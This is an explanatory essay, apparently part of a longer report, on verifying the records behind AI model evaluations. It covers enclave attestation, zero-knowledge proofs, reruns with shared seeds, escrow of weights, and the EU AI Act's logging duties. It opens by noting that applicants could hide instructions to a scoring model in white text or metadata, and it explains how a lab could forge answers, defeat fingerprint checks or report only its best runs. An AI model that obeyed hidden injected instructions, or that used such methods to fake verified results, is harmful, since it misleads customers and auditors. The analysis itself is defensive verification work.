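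Applicants might hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata, so the agency's software cleans each file and reports anything suspicious. The cleaning happens outside the enclave, so a dishonest agency could delete an inconvenient paragraph and present the rest as the cleaned text. The bundle contains digests from before and after the cleaning, so an auditor who has the original file and the cleaning program can repeat the cleaning and detect the deletion. An auditor who checks only the signature would miss it.

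Bicakci hasn't reported an implementation or measured the resources one would need. He notes that if the scoring guide favours certain styles of writing, the bundle proves only that the agency applied this flawed guide consistently.

### What physical attacks mean for attestation

An enclave protects its contents well against other software on the same machine, but less well against someone who can open the machine and connect equipment to it. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on enclaves, including one from 2025 that misleads the processor about which memory it is using. The workshop summary also describes protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited.

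The worst outcome for evaluation records is that an attacker extracts a chip's attestation key. They could then sign a report for any software, including a report of a test that never took place, and it would pass every check in the steps above. A lab that runs the test in its own data centre has the physical access needed to extract the key, and possibly a motive. If it rents the machine from an independent company, it would have to get that company's help or break in to reach the chip.

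Attestation reports include the version of the chip's firmware, so verifiers can reject versions with known flaws. This protects later tests, but it doesn't restore confidence in older reports. Timestamps help less with a hardware flaw than with a stolen signing key, because people may not know when the flaw was first exploited. The workshop's participants discussed tamper-detecting enclosures and outside sensors that measure a data centre's power use. These sensors show only roughly what the machines are doing, but they don't depend on a secret inside the chip.

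### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. To use one, the lab first publishes a commitment C to its weights. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then proves a statement of this form:

*I know weights W that match the commitment C, and running the model with W on x gives y.*

The verifier receives C, x, y and the proof, but never W. If the proof system is sound, the lab can't feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer that the committed model doesn't give. Nobody has to trust a chip or the owner of the computer. The proof doesn't show which model C stands for, so the lab also has to publish C with the model it sells.

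Producing the proof requires far more computation than writing the answer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models offered over an API, reports that a system named zkLLM takes less than 15 minutes to produce each proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). At 15 minutes each, proofs for 200 answers would take 50 hours. Some designs give up certainty for speed by having the provider commit to all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree and reveal only a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the prompt.

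Opinions differ on how soon full proofs will be practical for large models. Bicakci considers them a medium- to long-term option because they require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. The workshop summary reports that researchers have brought such proofs closer to practical use over the past two years, and calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years. As of late 2026, a lab could use full proofs for a few disputed answers from a mid-sized model, but proving every answer it sells would be impractical.

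A proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one customers use. Some systems prove results for a version that uses fixed-point numbers, with a set number of digits after the point, while the real model uses floating-point numbers and rounds differently. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out to prove statements about the real computation. The provider would commit to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. Anyone could then check a proof on an ordinary processor, without learning the number or width of the model's layers.

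Because floating-point results vary a little, the proposed statement allows some exceptions, but the share of computation outside the rounding tolerance and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule must each stay below a public threshold. In a 500-token answer to a multiple-choice question that ends with the chosen letter, the letter is 0.2% of the tokens. If the token threshold were higher than that, a lab could change the letter and still have a valid proof. An evaluator would have to insist on a lower threshold or require the final letter to follow the sampling rule exactly.

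### Rerunning recorded answers

A verifier who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. As with training, rounding differs between machines, so the verifier needs a way to tell these differences from those caused by a changed model or a forged answer.

One approach compares the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. In the TOPLOC method, the provider records a compact fingerprint of some activations for each answer. Unlike an ordinary digest, this fingerprint tolerates small numerical differences. The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model and compares the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one. According to *From Models to Services*, this exposes changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

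The fingerprint check doesn't expose a forged answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards, and record the matching fingerprint. In the running example, the lab could replace 18 wrong answers with right ones and compute new fingerprints for them. The replacements would pass because the check only confirms that the model can process those answers, and doesn't show whether the model wrote them.

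The verifier can close this gap by also repeating the random choices. Suppose a model answering a question gives the letter A a probability of 0.6200 and B the rest. The software derives a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and writes A if the number is below 0.6200. On the verifier's machine, rounding changes the probability to 0.6203. Both machines derive the same number from the seed, so they disagree only if it falls between 0.6200 and 0.6203, a 0.03% chance. If a cheaper model had been used instead and gave A a probability of 0.55, the chance of disagreement would be 7%.

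Forged answers stand out even more. If the number is 0.85, the model should write B on either machine. A recorded A would be a much larger discrepancy than rounding could explain, so the verifier can treat it as evidence of forgery while ignoring the occasional mismatch small enough to come from rounding.

*DiFR* (2025) develops this approach and argues that sharing the seed leaves a provider almost no freedom to cheat. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, so anyone can already check a provider of an open model this way without a seed. The paper demonstrates this in a small case study of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

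The paper also argues that checking a random sample gives high confidence in a provider's whole inference process, because systematic problems appear in every part of it. This argument is sound for a host that always runs a cheaper model, but less so when only a few answers are forged. If a lab forged 18 of 200 answers, a verifier who reran 20 at random would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of them, though a test this small could be rerun in full.

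The lab must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the results. If each answer had an independent 62% chance of being right, about one seed in 208 would give a score of at least 142 by luck. The lab could search for such a seed, record that run, and pass every check. To prevent this, the verifier can choose the seed after the lab has committed to its weights.

If nobody recorded a seed, a verifier can still compare many new answers from an API with answers from the reference weights. *From Models to Services* cites one such test, which used about ten samples per prompt and detected various distortions with a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a typical distortion about a quarter of the time. This kind of test checks what the API is serving now, so it can't confirm any particular answer in an old transcript.

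All these reruns require the model's weights. If the weights are secret, the verifier would have to be someone the lab trusts with them, or run the check inside an enclave and accept the enclave's limits.

### Tang's proposal and Anthropic's prototype

In August 2026, Audrey Tang, in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposed combining these methods. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the system a lab tested is the one they are using, or that the published transcript is complete. The proposal has three steps:

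1. The lab includes a digest of each released snapshot in the model's name and makes its answers exactly repeatable.
2. It runs the safety tests for its published report inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places an identical copy of the system in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it, and commits in advance to the conditions for its release. One possible condition is that public models have overtaken it on every risk the lab tracks.

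After the release, anyone can compare the digest and rerun the transcripts. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs until then to show that the committed model produced particular answers.

The plan's main strength is that the later rerun doesn't depend on the enclave. If someone had used a hardware flaw to forge the attestation, outsiders could expose the forgery by rerunning the computation with the released weights. The lab would also know from the start that outsiders will eventually check its transcripts. But that check could be years away, and customers and regulators have to rely on the results in the meantime. The plan also depends heavily on who decides that public models have overtaken the escrowed one, since a lab with something to hide could dispute this indefinitely. The escrow holder would need very strong security, because it would hold some of the most valuable files in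 the industry.

Anthropic pursued a narrower goal, planning a prototype of *provable inference*, which would sign a model's outputs in a way that ties them to a specific set of weights. In mid-2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* listed a September target date for the project. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. During development, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one extremely rare and harmless integrity error.

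Anthropic now uses the term "inference verification" because it aims for high assurance that nobody has altered the model's output, and it believes several methods can achieve this. The new name also reflects a weaker commitment to proof itself. The roadmap doesn't explain how the prototype works, give its error rates, or offer customers a way to run the check. The prototype may help Anthropic catch an intruder or a rogue employee who swaps the model or alters its answers, but an outside verifier must still trust Anthropic's report of the result.

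## What intact records can still hide

Suppose the lab itself wants customers to see 0.71. It can show them that number without editing its records, so every digest, signature and inclusion proof still verifies. It can enter false data before hashing, run tests it never logs, publish the best of several runs, choose the test after seeing the results, or keep an accurate record of a model that customers never use. Apart from the false data, every record in these cases can be genuine.

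### False data entered at the source

If a lab invents 18 right answers before it hashes anything, every later check passes. A record can also be wrong because the software that writes it relies on what other programs report. RuntimeGuard-AI, the prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, stores commitments to the model identity, user identity and time that a calling program supplies, but it doesn't authenticate them. If a program sends the questions to one model and reports the name of another, the log will contain a signed, correctly numbered entry about the wrong model.

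The remedy is to have someone other than the operator create the record. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in its guide to record-keeping that an organisation could give this job to an independent professional who doesn't develop or administer the system. An outside evaluator can go further by running the harness, keeping the questions secret and writing the log on its own machines. But if the evaluator uses an API, it still has to trust the lab about which model answered. An attested run ties the answers to particular weights, but if the lab trained those weights on the 200 questions, the score is still little evidence of the model's ability, even though it is authentic.

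### Runs that never reach the log

A log contains only what passes through the software that writes it. If an engineer calls the model directly, the call leaves no entry and no gap in the log's numbering. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* excludes this kind of bypass from the attacks it covers. Checking a log against its old heads can reveal that it was truncated, but not that a run was never logged.

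To find such runs, a verifier needs a record of activity that the operator didn't write. If an evaluator tests a model over an API, the provider counts the requests for billing. An invoice for 2,000 requests doesn't match a log that shows a single run of 200 requests, unless the evaluator can account for the other 1,800. A verifier can make a similar comparison with a cloud company's bill for processor time.

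Measuring total computing use is a poor way to find unrecorded tests when a lab tests its own model on its own machines. At the GPU speed that Schnabl and colleagues measured, generating 200 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 8 minutes on one GPU. That is less than a ten-millionth of a week's computing in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, so neither a power meter nor a total of GPU hours would reveal it. A detailed job schedule might, but the lab keeps that record too.

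### The best of several runs

Scores from honestly run tests still vary by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.62, its score on 200 questions has a *standard error*, or typical distance from 0.62, of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034.

Suppose the lab runs ten tests, each on 200 fresh questions, and publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the lab can expect to publish a score of about 0.67. The transcripts, marks and digests behind that score are all genuine.

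| Runs | Expected best score | Chance that at least one run reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.660 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.673 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.684 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.697 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.706 | 67% |

If the sales team had promised a customer 0.70, the lab would have about an even chance of reaching that score within 62 runs. Picking the best run gains less on longer tests. With 2,000 questions per run, the best of ten scores would be about 0.637. The gain is also smaller if every run uses the same 200 questions, because only the model's random choice of words changes between runs.

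*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. The paper found that a few companies could test many private variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The team found ten private variants from Google and none from any academic lab.

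The companies hadn't published these numbers, so Singh and colleagues estimated them from about 5,800 of the site's battles, collected between January and March 2025. These battles served as the independent record. The researchers consider the counts conservative.

The researchers didn't have the private scores, so they couldn't measure how much any company gained. Instead, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce this gap, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would still have ranked above those four models instead of below them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

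The paper's simulations are harder to rely on. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The leaderboard's organisers later objected that variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model. This criticism of the simulation is fair, but it doesn't apply to the two identical copies. Several of the authors also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

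Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once, perhaps to three. The site can enforce this because it runs the tests, but no outside party does so when a lab tests its own model. The lab could test the chosen model once more on fresh questions and publish only that result. The expected score would then be 0.62 again, because the lab would no longer be reporting the luckiest of several scores. But customers would have to trust that the lab ran this final test only once.

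### A test chosen after the results

The lab can also run one test and decide afterwards which part of it counts. Suppose the 200 questions fall into ten categories of 20, and the model is equally good at all of them. By chance, it will still score lower in some than in others. If the lab drops the three categories with the lowest scores and calls the remaining 140 questions the test, the expected score rises from 0.62 to about 0.67. The lab can get a similar effect by choosing among scorers, metrics or time limits once it has seen the results.

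The remedy is a plan that the lab commits to before the test. It could look like this:

```
plan          h17
model         h10
questions     200, drawn with a seed the verifier will supply
scorer        h12
runs          2, numbered 1 and 2
failed runs   keep the number, log the reason
report        both totals, each over all 200 questions
```

Here h17 is the salted digest of the lines below it. The lab gets a timestamp for h17 before the verifier supplies the seed. After the test, the lab reveals the plan and the salt, and the verifier checks that every run number has a record and that the published score follows the plan. If run 2 is missing, the lab has to explain why, whereas without the plan nobody would have known to expect it.

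A plan doesn't stop the lab from testing in secret beforehand. If the lab had chosen the questions itself, it could have tried several sets and registered a plan for the one with the best result. The late seed prevents this, unless the lab has prepared answers to the whole pool. A vague plan, such as a promise to report "the relevant categories", lets the lab decide later which categories to report. As with other commitments, the verifier has to know how many plans the lab registered.

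*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* used a plan of this kind for its speed measurements. The plan specified four modes of operation, three numbers of worker threads and three prompt sizes, with 20 repetitions of each combination. It also specified in advance which combination would appear in the main table. The paper reported all 720 results. The program ran the measurements in random order, would not reuse an output folder, and hashed the source files at the start and end to show that the code hadn't changed. These precautions make it hard to mix results from different runs unnoticed, but they wouldn't reveal an earlier full set of measurements in another folder.

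### A record that is precise about the wrong thing

A record can identify a model exactly and still be useless to a customer who gets a different model. Abraham and Bucknall ask whether each published evaluation names a unique version, whether outsiders can still use that version over the API, and whether the evaluation describes its method well enough for someone else to repeat the test. They consider the chain from evaluation to product established only if all three answers are yes. A digest helps identify the version but does not keep an old version available.

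According to Singh and colleagues, nothing guaranteed that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard was the one the company offered through its public API.

A test can also measure something other than what readers assume. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of this data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. Perfect records could contain both win rates, and a customer who took the increase as a sign of general ability would still be wrong.

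Alongside a score, a lab can state which model snapshot and settings it tested and what the test is meant to measure. A verifier can compare that snapshot with the one on sale, if the provider discloses enough. The customer may be the only one who can judge whether the test's 200 questions represent their own work.

### Random re-runs

Random checks, like those of training segments, also work for a log of evaluations. If 5% of the records are false and the verifier checks 60, the chance that at least one of the 60 is false is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This calculation assumes that:

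- the lab committed to every record before the verifier chose, and couldn't predict the choice
- each check recognises a false record, since with checks that miss half of them the chance falls to 78%
- the lab can't withhold a chosen record, so the verifier has to count a "lost" transcript as a failure
- the false records are on the list, because nobody can draw a run that the lab never logged

A sample of 60 records would probably miss a single false one, even if that record persuaded the customer to buy. If all 60 pass, the verifier still can't rule out that a few per cent of the rest are false.

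Re-running a single test reveals little about selective reporting. If the lab published 0.67 as the best of ten runs, a new run on fresh questions would score 0.62 on average, but two honest runs of this model typically differ by about that much. If the verifier repeated 60 different tests and the lab had selected the best of ten every time, the new scores would average about 0.05 lower than the published ones, while luck would move that average by less than 0.01. A regulator who audits many tests can therefore detect habitual selective reporting, which a customer with one result can't.

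### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or help decide whom to hire. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to spot dangerous situations and major changes to a system, and to monitor how it works in use. For remote biometric identification, they must also record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

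| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider (the company that develops or sells the system) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

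AESIA's guide reproduces the text of Article 19, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the matching duty for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the regulation, the burden is heavier than expected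 partly because of delays in preparing technical standards.

The three articles don't require tamper-evident logs or mention hashes, signatures or outside copies, so an operator could keep its logs in an editable text file and still comply with their wording. AESIA recommends protecting records with access controls, redundant servers and copies in another location. It describes authentic records as ones that unauthorised users haven't tampered with, but an operator can authorise itself to change them.

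The duties also concern a system's use more than its testing. A passage in Annex IV of the Act is more relevant to the lab's evaluation. According to AESIA, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must include test logs and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. A signed report can still be false, but an investigator can question the person who signed it.

The law can also punish omissions that no digest reveals. Under the 2026 regulation, companies that the EU's AI Office supervises for their AI systems can be fined for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If the Office asked for every run of a test and the lab supplied one of ten, the lab would risk a fine even though that record was genuine. But the Office would have to know to ask for every run, and then find out about the other nine. It can act up to five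 years after an infringement, but by then the company may have lawfully deleted its logs.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Abraham and Bucknall report that it covers documentation, monitoring and reports of updates, but they say such frameworks often fail to define which changes require disclosure or a new evaluation. The July 2025 version asks companies to protect their documentation from unintended alterations, but this doesn't cover deliberate alterations by the company itself.

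Technical standards may eventually add detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, was still a final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as one. The related European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning that it isn't yet a standard. It covers log protection, the system's life cycle and privacy together in less than a page, so it is unlikely to prescribe a tamper-evident design in detail.

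### Whether such records give poor evidence false authority

A reader who sees "cryptographically verified" next to a score may trust the score more, although the check shows only that the bytes have not changed. The score of 0.62 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, and a digest makes it look more exact than it is. A lab with a limited budget might also spend money on signatures when more test questions would have been a better use of it.

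RuntimeGuard-AI shows how technical language can mislead. A 2026 journal paper on the system claimed to provide tamper-evident accountability for high-risk AI under EU law and described an architecture based on zero-knowledge proofs. The program contained only a dummy proof circuit, and the released prototype didn't reproduce the paper's performance claims. Readers couldn't have known this without examining the code. The system's author later disclosed these problems in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, removed the circuit and made narrower claims.

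Even so, good records narrow a dispute. Without them, a lab can answer doubts about a score by saying that a file was damaged or that the test used another version. A client who has kept a signed receipt can demand the matching record and proof that it is in the log. The dispute is then about whether the model really gave those 200 answers, which a re-run can help settle.

Records also make lying riskier, because a lab that lies must commit early to a detailed story consistent with invoices, re-runs and the memories of colleagues. If a lab signed a plan for one run and an employee later reveals nine others, the lab can hardly claim it left them out by mistake.

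This reply is convincing when someone checks the records and a failed check has consequences. The private tests on Chatbot Arena came to light because a competitor spent three months collecting data. The objection is stronger for a customer who never opens the transcripts, because the word "verified" makes them more confident without giving them more evidence. A lab can reduce this danger by replacing that word with a plain description of the checks, such as "file unchanged since the day of the test; one run planned and one reported; no outside re-run".
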